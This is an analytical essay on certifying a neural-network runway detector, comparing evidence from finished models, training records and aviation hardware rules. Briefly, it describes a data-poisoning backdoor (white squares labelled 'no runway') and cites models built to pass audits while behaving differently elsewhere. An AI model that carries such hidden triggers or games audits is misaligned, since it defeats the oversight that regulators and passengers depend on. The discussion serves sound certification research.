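Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) showed in *FullCert* how to prove algorithm robustness for neural networks. They treat training as a function A that turns a dataset D into weights, θ = A(D), and consider every dataset in which each training value differs from its value in D by at most ε. The prediction for an input x has a certificate if the models trained on these datasets all give the correct answer.

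FullCert trains once with ranges instead of numbers, because nobody can train infinitely many models. Each pixel starts as a range, so the output, the error and each adjustment to the weights also become ranges. After training, each weight is a range that contains every value it could have had. The program then runs the input x through these ranges. It can also let x vary, which gives a guarantee against changes to the training data and the input together.

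The ranges also include weights that no permitted dataset would produce, so the program can fail to certify a prediction that is stable. According to Lorenz and colleagues, certifying training is much harder than certifying a finished model because an attacker can alter many training examples at once, and because training involves many passes through the network, each of which makes the ranges looser. They cite an earlier method whose probabilistic guarantees covered changes to two pixels in a training set of 100 handwritten digits.

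Such a proof requires the training data, the starting weights and the training procedure, so an evaluator who has only the two artifacts can't begin it.

An authority that approves one fixed detector may not need this guarantee for its claim about performance, because a test on fresh images measures the detector's performance whatever data it was trained on. The guarantee matters more for faults that neither tests nor local certificates are likely to find. Suppose somebody had added training images with a small white square beside the runway and labelled them "no runway". The detector might then miss any runway with such a square next to it. The certification images would probably contain no such square. Certificates around those images would not help either, because turning a black patch of 10 by 10 pixels white moves an image a distance of about 17, again far beyond the radii that smoothing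 can certify. The squares would, however, be visible in the training images.

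## Many models from the same training data

Durand and colleagues play down training records partly because developers could design many different models from the same training and validation data. Other researchers conclude from the same fact, called model multiplicity, that a model can pass a test and still behave unpredictably elsewhere. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different claims.

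### One fact, two arguments

Durand and colleagues conclude that the applicant should trace and test the model itself, because the training data do not determine which model is on the aircraft.

Many models get the same score on a test of one kind of input but behave differently on other kinds. Developers can't tell from the score which of these models they have, so the critics argue that a claim about other inputs needs separate evidence. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

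This argument does not justify relying on training records. If two models with identical training data behave differently in fog, an authority can't tell from a record of the data which one handles fog better. At most, the record can give the authority a reason to test the finished model in fog. Both arguments therefore lead to testing the finished model, but they differ on how much the test has to cover.

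The effect also occurs in models far simpler than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days they stay infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at 0.2 per day, so no one can tell them apart from early case counts. In the standard epidemic model, the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted this kind of model to simulated early data, and the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value they gave the fitting program.

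### Changing only the random seed

A random seed is the number from which a training program generates its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, the type of network inside Xwing's detector, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also took one much larger network, already trained on another image collection, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times, similar to how Xwing started from public weights. They tested all the copies on ImageNet photographs that a program had degraded and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

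| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on degraded ones. However, the average drop in score was much larger than the differences between copies. Every copy did badly on pixelated images, and no choice of seed would have made one acceptable. For a certificate, the change in the images is the main danger here, and the seed adds a smaller uncertainty.

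An experiment with medical images is closer to what might happen to an aircraft. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the difference was too large to be explained by the small number of new images (287, against 3,712). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable confidence scores on the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their scores clearly differed on the fifth. In a similar experiment with a model for skin conditions, chance could explain most of the variation between skin types.

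D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified neural network mathematically. They found that a small shift in all the inputs can triple the error of one model while hardly affecting another that is equally accurate on ordinary data. If one model passes a stress test, that may therefore be little evidence that a retrained copy would pass.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides the best evidence that seeds matter less. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. After the longest training, average accuracy was 94.42%, but some copies scored above 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The copies in the best quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Most of the variation between seeds came from the limited number of test images. The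 variance of the copies' true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance of their scores, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and a difference between the training and test data. The second is what D'Amour and colleagues studied, so the two sets of results are compatible. A developer who retrains on the same images will probably get a detector that performs about as well on similar images but may do better or worse on other kinds. Even 0.03 percentage points is 3 in 10,000, though, which is three times the runway detector's ceiling. Jordan's classifiers were wrong on more than 5% of images, so the experiment doesn't show how much detectors that almost never fail would vary between seeds.

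### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

Networks trained on the same data to nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how stable they are. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits with different seeds and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran the verification program α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, allowing five minutes per image. At one size of permitted change to the image, the program proved an average of 54.3% of the images stable. The standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points for this percentage and 0.057 points for accuracy. For ten networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviations were up to 11.8 points for images proved stable and 0.198 points for accuracy.

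Training optimised only for accuracy, so it did not favour stable networks over unstable ones. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier, which counts an image as unproved if the check times out.

A verifier proves properties of one specific model, so developers could choose the seed that does best. Le and Cao discuss this option and object that it amounts to tuning the seed on the test images, and that a large gain from a different seed gives little confidence that the model has learned the structure of its task. Even so, a proof that one set of weights is stable around one image holds however the developers chose the weights.

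However, choosing the best seed could exaggerate the share of new images around which the model is stable. Le and Cao tested this by comparing the two halves of their 100 images. For digits, the networks that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, and Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on others. The frost result is weak evidence for this, because the networks may hardly have differed at all. At the size of change where the correlation was lowest, their results had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and chance alone could produce almost 5 points with 100 images. If the networks hardly differed, no seed had a real advantage that could show up in both halves. An authority can address the risk of exaggeration as it would for accuracy, by running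 the verifier on images that the developers have not seen.

### How much two good models can disagree

Statisticians call the set of models that score nearly as well as the best one a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models whose test error is at most ε higher than that of a reference model with satisfactory performance. Listing all its members is usually impractical, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

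Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures of how much the members disagree in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the reference model with another member. Ambiguity is the share of predictions that at least one member would change. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports their results on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the reference model could disagree with it on more than 17% of predictions, and 44% of predictions depended on the choice of model.

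Such figures sound alarming for a certificate, but the possible disagreement depends on how often the models are wrong. Suppose every input has one correct output. If two models give different outputs for an input, at least one of them is wrong. The share of uses on which they disagree, d, therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates:

d ≤ e₁ + e₂ ≤ 2e

where e is the higher of the two error rates. The models reach the limit if they are equally accurate and never make a mistake on the same input. Reoffending is hard to predict, so good models are often wrong about it and have plenty of room to disagree. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 were wrong on 24.1% of ordinary photographs, which allows disagreement on up to 48.2%. On average, two copies disagreed on 16.0%. On ObjectNet they were wrong on 74.1%, so the limit is no limit at all, and they disagreed on 50.9%.

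(For a detector that returns coordinates, a correct output is one within some tolerance of the true position. Two detectors that are both correct to within 5 pixels can still place a corner up to 10 pixels apart, so only a larger gap counts as disagreement.)

Any two runway detectors that meet the ceiling of 1 failure in 10,000 approaches can disagree on at most 2 approaches in 10,000. If the developers had ended up with a different detector that met the same ceiling, the airline would therefore have noticed almost no difference within the tested distribution. This is a strong point in favour of Durand and colleagues.

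However, this limit applies to the average over all approaches, so the disagreements can all fall in one rare kind of approach. If landings at dusk in rain make up 1% of approaches, two detectors could disagree on up to 2e/0.01, or 2%, of those landings. The table compares two hypothetical detectors with the same overall failure probability.

| Failure probability | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
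| All approaches | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At dusk in rain (1% of approaches) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other approaches | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All approaches, if dusk and rain rise to 20% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

Both detectors have exactly the same chance of passing the zero-failure test on randomly chosen approaches, so we can't distinguish them by that test, or by their training data if both were trained on the same images. If the airline moves to rainier routes, detector A fails 20 times as often as the ceiling allows, while detector B still meets it. The 2e limit gives no bound for conditions that the test never included, such as a new camera.

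Luck and colleagues deliberately built models like detector A. Their decision trees answer every audit case correctly and deny almost everyone else. In theory, a model can also have hidden behaviour that neither testing it nor inspecting its weights would reveal.

Two models can agree on every test image for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. One detector might find the runway by its painted markings and another by its edge lights, and the two detectors would disagree only when the paint had faded. Comparing which parts of an image influence each model most can suggest such a difference, but the paper cautions that this is not conclusive evidence about how the models work.

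Two detectors that miss the same share of images can fail on different shares of approaches, depending on how the misses cluster. The 2e limit is therefore useful to an authority only if e is measured per approach. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) describes a similar problem in forecasting, where equally accurate models predict different trajectories and measures computed one point at a time can't detect the difference.

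If two detectors disagree on a share d of approaches, at least one of them fails on d/2 or more, and an applicant can measure d without labelling any images. Suppose Xwing ran a second detector on the recordings of its ordinary flights and the two disagreed on 1 approach in 1,000. At least one would then have a failure probability of at least 1 in 2,000, which is five times the ceiling, and Xwing could examine the approaches on which they disagreed. Agreement would prove little, because both detectors could miss the same runway. A few extra models may be enough for this check. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), which studies predictions about people, small sets of models closely approximated the disagreement among about 2 million models, provided the small sets varied in their training data as well as their settings.

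### The same weights from different data

One training set can lead to many models, and one model can come from many training sets. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) found that a company asked to remove someone's data from a model might be able to claim, without changing any weights, that it had never used the data.

Thudi and colleagues exploit the way training averages over small batches of examples. Xwing's program, for instance, handles four images at a time. Each image pushes a weight up or down, and the program applies the average. If four images push a weight by 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.1. Four other images that push it by 0.4, 0, −0.1 and 0.1 give the same average and so the same new weight. Someone who has a log of the training run could replace a batch that contains an unwanted image with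 another batch that gives nearly the same update. The altered log would lead to the same final weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and prove that it is more likely to be possible as the batches grow. They conclude that nobody can show from the weights what a model was or wasn't trained on, and that an auditor has to examine how the company trained it.

Forging is harder in practice than the example suggests, because the two batches have to match for every weight, not just one. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the known methods match. A verifier who repeats a training step usually gets slightly different weights because of rounding. For a small digit classifier, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ on another type. When a forger replaced a whole batch,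 the error at the usual precision was at least 10,000 times larger than these rounding differences. Replacing one example in a batch of 100, in a low-precision number format, sometimes produced errors as small as the rounding differences, but not consistently throughout training.

A verifier who knows how much noise to expect can therefore detect the existing forgeries. Setting the threshold is difficult when the original hardware is no longer available. Suliman and colleagues measured no error when they used the same software and hardware in deterministic mode, so a verifier with that setup could reject any difference. They cite Baluta and colleagues' earlier proof that the known methods can't produce an exact match. They also conjecture that finding valid images which give exactly the same update may be computationally infeasible.

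Xwing trains in deterministic mode, so an authority could apply the strictest version of this check. It would need the training images, the order in which the program used them and preferably the intermediate weights as well as the final ones.

Weights carry some traces of their origin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes methods that reconstruct from weights alone which models descend from which others. These methods could help confirm which public model Xwing started from, but they wouldn't show which runways were in the training images. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that the developer produce a tamper-evident chain of records during training, which a verifier can later query about individual examples. For instance, the verifier can check whether test data got into the training run. According to the paper, this check requires only the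 final model and the record chain. To check the opposite kind of false claim, that the developers left an example out when they used it, the verifier also needs the training data.

### One model or every model a recipe can produce

Here, a recipe means everything that goes into training except the random choices. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) distinguishes how well one finished model performs from how well a recipe performs on average over random draws of the training data and the seed. The first is easy to measure with enough fresh test data, even if the training process is unknown, but the second is much harder.

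The simplest way to test a recipe is to train a model on a fresh dataset, check it on one new case, and repeat with fresh data each time. For the runway detector, 29,956 such rounds without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the recipe's average failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. Xwing used 45 real flights for training, so each round would need 46 flights, including one for the check. The test would take about 1.4 million flights, or 66 years at 400 flights a week. At that rate, testing one finished detector to the same standard takes 75 weeks.

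Reusing the data more cleverly would hardly help. Luo and Barber prove that, when there can be up to one error per use, no method that treats the recipe as a black box can do much better without further assumptions. Assuming the recipe is fairly stable doesn't help either, unless it is so stable that every training run performs essentially the same. Jordan's results suggest that some recipes come close to this when only the seed changes, but Jordan did not vary the training data.

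A low average failure rate across a recipe's training runs would not establish the failure rate of any particular detector. The recipe could average 1 failure in 10,000 approaches if one run in 10,000 produced a detector that always failed and all the others produced detectors that never failed.

A narrower claim would keep the training data fixed and cover only the seed. If 59 detectors with different seeds all met the ceiling, an authority could be 95% confident that at least 95% of seeds give an acceptable detector. Establishing that all 59 met it would take about 71,000 approaches without a miss for each detector, after allowing for 59 chances of a lucky pass. The same approaches could be used to test all 59, but detectors that each fail only once in 100,000 approaches would together miss about 42 runways during the test.

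The claims in the certificate that Durand and colleagues have in mind are all about a single model: its score on the certification dataset, its failure probability in the operational design domain and its stability around a given image. They would still be true if every other model from the same recipe were useless. The existence of other models only means that the evaluator has to measure these properties on the actual model, in every condition that the claim covers.

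Claims about future models depend on the recipe. If Xwing adds an airport, retrains and asks the authority to accept the new detector with less testing, it is claiming that its recipe reliably produces good detectors. Claims of algorithm robustness are also about recipes, as are claims that one training method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that, in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to show that one method is better.

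Showing that the weights came from particular data requires a record of the training run that produced them. An applicant who wants a certificate for one frozen detector can reasonably point out that the training data do not determine it. But if the applicant wants lighter testing for each new version, they are relying on the training recipe, which includes the data.

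## How far hardware certification is a precedent

Durand and colleagues support their claim that two artifacts are enough with a comparison to aircraft hardware. When they make the claim, they write "akin to hardware certification", but earlier in the paper they compare their black-box approach to "hardware qualification". Qualification tests a finished unit, while certification also draws on design data, inspections, failure calculations and, for electronics, evidence about how engineers developed the design. The comparison supports their claim only if hardware could be certified without that additional evidence.

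### What stands behind an approved part

An applicant first has to define the part. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, part of the online code of American federal regulations, calls this definition the type design. It consists mainly of drawings and specifications, plus the dimensions, materials and processes that determine structural strength. Processes matter because they can affect a part's strength in ways that its material and dimensions don't reveal. For example, two steel bolts of the same alloy and size can differ greatly in strength if the factory hardened only one of them.

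Inspection then connects the tested article to its type design. Before the FAA tests an article, the applicant must show that its materials, parts and manufacturing processes match that design. The eCFR's *Inspection and tests* also forbids any change to the article between that check and the test, unless the FAA authorises one. To make later copies, a manufacturer must have a quality system that controls suppliers, processes and measuring equipment, and must test each aircraft, engine and propeller it makes. A company that builds jet engines under a type certificate alone must run each one for at least five hours at maximum continuous thrust.

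Environmental qualification shows that the equipment works in the conditions it will meet on board. The FAA's *RTCA Document DO-160 versions D, E, F, and G* (2011) accepts an industry standard, DO-160, that covers temperature, humidity, vibration, salt fog, fungus and other conditions. In one test, technicians give a running unit three shocks of 6 g in each orientation. In another, they spray a unit for 8 hours with fluids it may meet in service, let it dry for 16 hours, and do this three times. The manufacturer records which tests it ran and how severe they were, and the installer compares that record with the conditions where the unit will be installed. The FAA's circular on system safety adds that conditions in service should be no more severe than those in the tests.

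DO-160 does not measure how long a unit will last, so engineers estimate this from the failure rates of its components. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they ask what happens to the aircraft if each component fails. In a fault tree, they start with a dangerous event and trace the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose a camera unit contains a sensor, a power supply and a processor that fail 2, 3 and 5 times per million hours, and the unit stops if any one of them fails. The unit then fails about once in 100,000 hours. An aircraft with two independent units would lose both in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if both units draw power through one connector that fails once in 10 million hours, the aircraft would lose both about a thousand times as often. The FAA therefore counts failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure.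 It also tells designers to assume that any single element will fail, however unlikely, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic.

Hardware can meet failure-rate limits that are too low for any test to confirm. To support a figure of one failure in 10 billion hours for a pair of cameras, manufacturers multiply failure rates they can measure and argue that the cameras fail independently. A neural network has no equivalent, because its parts are weights, and a single weight has no failure rate to look up or add to the others.

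### Exact copies

Weights define a model more exactly than drawings define a part. A drawing that specifies a 10-millimetre shaft also gives a tolerance, perhaps 0.02 millimetres either way, and every shaft the factory makes is slightly different. Tests on one shaft are evidence about the others only because the quality system keeps them all within tolerance. A copy of a weights file must match the original exactly, and comparing hashes serves as the conformity inspection. If the executable and the computer match too, a test result for one copy holds for every copy. On this point, Durand and colleagues have better evidence than hardware applicants do.

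It is less clear which step of machine learning corresponds to manufacture. If manufacture is copying the model file, then training is part of design, and an authority that wants evidence about the design will ask about training. If manufacture is training, with the data as raw material, then the hardware rules require information about the process too, as they do for the hardened bolt.

Durand and colleagues could reply that an evaluator can read every number in a weights file but cannot see a bolt's heat treatment by looking at the bolt. That is true, but reading the numbers does not tell the evaluator what the model will do. The FAA calls both the weights and the properties of training datasets "often inscrutable to human review". This also weakens the other side of the argument, because an authority would find training records harder to interpret than an engineering drawing.

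### Between the test points

Qualification tests cover a limited number of conditions, often the extremes. Engineers can rely on them because physical properties usually change gradually. Suppose a signal takes 8 nanoseconds to cross a chip at 20 °C, each extra degree adds 0.01 nanoseconds, and the design allows up to 10 nanoseconds. At 85 °C the signal takes 8.65 nanoseconds, so the chip is fast enough at every temperature from 20 °C to 85 °C. The FAA asks chip designers to check timing in this way across variations in temperature, supply voltage and fabrication.

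There are exceptions, such as a bracket that survives vibration at low and high frequencies but breaks at its resonant frequency in between. Engineers understand resonance, though, and the DO-160 vibration tests include scans through the frequencies.

A network can misbehave between test points without any such warning. Let x be the density of fog, from 0 for clear air to 1 for the thickest fog in the operational design domain, and suppose that a detector misses the runway whenever the following quantity exceeds 0.5:

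g(x) = 100 · [max(x − 0.50, 0) − 2 · max(x − 0.51, 0) + max(x − 0.52, 0)]

Three ordinary network units can compute a quantity that is 0 up to a fog density of 0.50, rises to 1 at 0.51, and is 0 again from 0.52 onwards. The detector fails at every density between 0.505 and 0.515, but an evaluator who tests at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 (the thickest fog) sees no miss.

Whether tests can rule out misses in the gaps between them depends on the Lipschitz constant L, the most that g can change per unit of fog density. If two tests a distance s apart both give g = 0, g cannot rise above L · s/2 between them. With tests 0.25 apart and L = 2, g could reach at most 0.25, and the five tests would prove that the detector never misses. In the example L is 100, so the limit is 12.5 and the tests prove nothing about the gaps. Engineers know from physics that L is small for a physical part, but the value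 they can calculate for a deep network is usually far too large to help.

The example is contrived, and training may rarely produce such a narrow pocket along a natural condition like fog. But Durand and colleagues identify instability under small input changes as a major failure mode of learned models. Their sampling method rightly does not rely on extremes, but it therefore differs from the method that makes hardware qualification inexpensive.

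### Wear and mistakes

Most of the failure rates in a hardware analysis are for parts that worked and then broke, but a model does not wear out. If the detector misses the runway in a certain image, it has had that fault since the developers froze the weights, and it will miss the runway every time the same executable processes that image on the same computer.

The FAA's numerical ceilings apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards, the kind for which British officials derived the figure of one in a billion for Concorde. They took one severe accident per million flight hours as the prevailing rate, attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, and divided that share among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA handles design mistakes mainly through development assurance, which has no failure rate attached. The draft aviation standard for machine learning,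 SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), makes the same distinction. It treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct or incorrect, and treats only the supporting hardware as random.

A failure probability for the detector still makes sense, because the weather and the runways vary even though the detector does not. But it can't be used in a fault tree as if it were a breakage rate. Suppose the detector misses the runway on 1 approach in 10,000. If the misses were independent, like camera breakages, an aircraft with two copies of the detector would miss on 1 approach in 100 million. But two copies that receive the same image miss the runway together, so the rate is still 1 in 10,000. A second approach in the same fog may not help much either.

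Different algorithms might do better than two copies of the same one. Durand and colleagues mention running several vision-based landing algorithms in parallel and checking that they agree. If they all used the same camera, though, they could all fail from one of the common causes on the FAA's list, a failed sensor that supplies several systems. The list also includes design errors.

Systematic errors also affect the whole fleet at once. An unfamiliar kind of runway lighting could make the detector fail on all 35 of Xwing's aircraft on the same night, whereas a cracked lens disables it on only one. Maintenance checks don't protect against a model's blind spot, because it is there from the first flight and the model would pass the same check every time. Checks do limit how long a hardware fault stays hidden. For a backup that can break without anyone noticing, the FAA accepts a limit of 1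 in 1,000 on the failure rate multiplied by the time the fault may stay hidden, so a unit that fails once in 100,000 hours needs a check every 100 hours.

One advantage over hardware is that engineers who learn of a miss can replay the stored image and reproduce it, which is often impossible with an intermittent electrical fault. They can then send a corrected model to every aircraft.

Engineers using failure modes and effects analysis can trace the effects only of failures they have thought of. The method could in principle cover design errors as well as breakages, but the FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a learned component "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

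### Simple and complex electronics

The hardware most like a network is a custom chip, whose logic engineers design for one purpose. A mistake in the logic appears in every copy, and changing one bit of the input can change the whole output. Shock tests and component failure rates therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the logic is right, so the industry wrote a separate standard, DO-254, in 2000. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explains how to apply it.

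The FAA classifies a custom chip as simple only if a comprehensive combination of tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior", and as complex otherwise.

A chip that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which an engineer could test in 72 minutes at a million tests a second. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers at that rate would take about 585,000 years, so the engineer would need analysis to cover the untested pairs, which the regular structure of a multiplier may well allow. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits, and a network's weights have no regular structure that an engineer could analyse in the same way.

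The FAA also cautions that an item made entirely of simple items may itself be complex. Neural networks are an extreme case, because each step is arithmetic that is easy to check, but the network as a whole is complex.

For a simple chip, the FAA expects the applicant to define the functions, verify them completely, keep the design under control with instructions for reproducing it, and check that the finished device conforms. Durand and colleagues propose something close to this for a model, with the architecture and weights as the instructions for reproducing it and the certification dataset as the means of verifying it. But the FAA asks for so little paperwork for simple chips because their verification is complete, and 3,488 images of runways are only a sample of the model's possible inputs.

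Certifying a complex chip also requires evidence from its development. The table compares the main items of that evidence with what a network's developers could offer.

| Evidence for a complex chip | Assurance levels | Counterpart for a network |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are correct and complete | A, B and C | The same check, on requirements for the whole model |
| The detailed design traces to the requirements | A and B | None, since no weight has a requirement of its own |
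| The detailed design follows design standards | A, B and C | Standards for architecture, data and training, where the industry has agreed on them |
| The tools that turned the design into a device ran properly | A, B and C | Records of the conversion to the inference model |
| The test cases cover the requirements | A, B and C | A review of the certification dataset against the operational design domain |
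| Requirements define the behaviour expected in abnormal conditions | A and B | Requirements for glare or a dirty lens, for example |
| Tests exercise the code that describes the design, if the applicant uses this method | A and B | A figure of little value, because one image exercises the whole network |

The runway detector is level C, which supports Durand and colleagues' argument more than their own comparison does. The two items that suit a network worst, tracing the design to requirements and measuring code coverage, apply only to levels A and B. At level D, the FAA does not require applicants to use this guidance. An applicant could therefore argue that a network can meet every requirement of hardware practice for a function at level C or D.

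Level C would still require more than two artifacts. An applicant has to show that the requirements are right, that the tests cover them and that the design follows a standard. For a learned model, the design decisions include which images to collect, how to label them and how long to train. If data determine a model's behaviour much as instructions determine a program's, as Delseny and colleagues hold, then reviewing the training data is the closest equivalent to reviewing the detailed design.

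Very small networks may be an exception, since the leading verification program settled every contest problem about collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. The FAA lets applicants propose criteria for simplicity, and a developer who could prove that such a network meets every requirement would have a reasonable case for the lighter treatment. Nobody can yet provide such proof for a detector that takes camera images.

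The FAA has declined to extend the hardware standard, DO-254, to learned models. In its 2024 roadmap, published a year after Durand and colleagues' paper, the agency wrote that the standard's validation and verification methods "fall short when applied to AI" because the weights and training data are hard for people to review and may differ greatly from what design assurance normally analyses. It also called its existing guidance on complex hardware inadequate for learned components.

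The statement rules out treating the hardware standard as a ready-made precedent, but it does not settle whether black-box evidence can be enough. The same roadmap proposes an industry standard for validating some learned algorithms as black boxes, where that strategy is adequate. It suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by more tests on the system and the aircraft.

### Qualification inside a safe system

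On a more generous reading of the comparison, Durand and colleagues say only that an authority can judge a learned component from the outside, as it judges a unit on a test bench, while the rest of the aircraft protects against the component's failures. They write that safety belongs to the whole system and not to a component, and they keep conventional monitoring software around the detector.

This fits the FAA's fail-safe principle well. Designers must assume that any single element will fail, including the detector, so the important question is whether the aircraft remains safe when it does. For failures graded as major, the FAA considers the analysis of a redundant system usually complete once it shows that the channels are isolated from each other and that each is reliable enough. A runway detector backed by a radio landing aid could plausibly pass such an analysis.

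Both conditions still need evidence, however. Showing that a component is "reliable enough" means estimating its failure probability, which is difficult with a small dataset. It is easy to argue that a camera and a radio receiver are isolated from each other, but the isolation of two networks depends on whether they learned from the same images, which only the training records could show. Hardware applicants can often avoid such questions by citing the satisfactory service history of similar equipment, which the FAA usually accepts for major failures, but a new kind of detector has no such history.

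Qualification alone has also never been enough for hardware approval. The tested unit comes with a type design, a conformity inspection and a safety assessment, plus DO-254 evidence if it contains a complex chip. Durand and colleagues keep the safety assessment and have a better conformity check than hardware allows, but they leave out the evidence about how the complex part was designed. Hardware practice permits that omission only for devices that tests and analysis can cover completely, or for functions whose failure matters little. A network that finds runways in camera images at level C meets neither condition.

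## What records of training add, and what authorities ask for

For a complex chip, the FAA asks how engineers developed the design because nobody can test every input. People who want to see a model's training records reason the same way. They also point out that records show whether the certification data stayed out of development, help engineers explain failures, and help authorities judge updates, and that some claims, such as those about privacy, concern the training itself. All of this is true, but only some of it means an applicant has to hand its records to an authority.

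### Whether good records bound a failure rate

Testing cannot show that a model meets the strictest limits on failure rates. Xwing's fleet would have to fly for about 140,000 years without a miss to support a rate of 1 in a billion. European guidance starts from the same limitation. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can certify a model over a large input space.

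Records alone do not fill this gap, because nothing converts them into a failure probability. Even if an applicant shows that two people checked every label, that no image appears twice and that the developers kept to their plan, the detector could still miss one runway in a thousand. The only way to estimate a failure probability from a process is to look at how its earlier products performed. If 20 detectors from the same process had all met their ceilings, the 95% upper limit on the share of the process's detectors that exceed theirs would still be about 14%. If the ceilings are too low for any test to verify, nobody could have found out whether the earlier detectors met them.

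The FAA doesn't assign failure rates to development assurance levels either, so conventional software has the same weakness. But conventional avionics software has decades of service history, while learned components have almost none.

Records can still change how confident an assessor should be. An assessor might start out thinking that a detector is as likely to be sound as unsound. If 90% of sound detectors and 45% of unsound ones have clean records, a clean record raises the probability that this one is sound to two thirds. If 80% of unsound detectors have clean records, the probability rises only to 53%. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how often unsound detectors have one, and authorities have approved too few learned systems to know how often that is.

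### Separation, causes and updates

Records of which images went into which set matter when one flying programme supplies both the development and the certification data, as Durand and colleagues propose. These records are reliable only if the applicant keeps them honestly and carefully.

Finding the cause of a failure can require the training data. Suppose the detector starts to miss wet runways at dusk. The training set may have had no such images, the labellers may have marked the edge of a reflection instead of the edge of the runway, or the conversion to 8-bit numbers may have removed a faint contrast. An engineer can check for the last fault by running the trained model and the inference model on the same image. To tell the other two apart, the engineer needs the training images and labels. The distinction matters because missing images call for new flights, while wrong labels only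 need correcting.

Durand and colleagues could answer that this is the applicant's job, and that the authority only has to test the corrected version. That is mostly right, but after an accident the authority also has to decide what to do about other aircraft. If the same contractor labelled images for several manufacturers, their detectors may share the fault, and comparing the hashes of the weights would not reveal it. For this purpose, the applicant has to keep its training records and the authority needs the right to see them, but the applicant doesn't have to submit them in advance.

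If Xwing updated its detector by retraining it with 600 images from a new airport and changed nothing else, an evaluator could use the training records to decide where to look first. The records would not justify skipping the other tests, because D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies of a model can behave differently on unusual inputs even when only the random seed has changed.

### Claims about the training itself

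Some claims are not about the finished model at all, and differential privacy is the clearest case. A training procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy with a small ε, a training result is almost as likely without any one person's record as with it. The definition compares probabilities, and a weights file is only one result. A procedure that outputs the same file whatever the data is perfectly private, while one that outputs that file only when a particular person's record is present is not private at all. Both can produce the same weights, so examining the weights cannot establish that training was differentially private.

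The same goes for a claim that the developers had the right to use their data, because no one can tell from the weights whether a licence or consent form exists.

A certificate for a runway detector makes neither claim, so an applicant can fairly object that both are irrelevant. The objection is weaker in Europe. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list objectives on personal data privacy and unfair bias, and relate EASA's ethics assessment to articles of the EU's AI Act, including the one on data.

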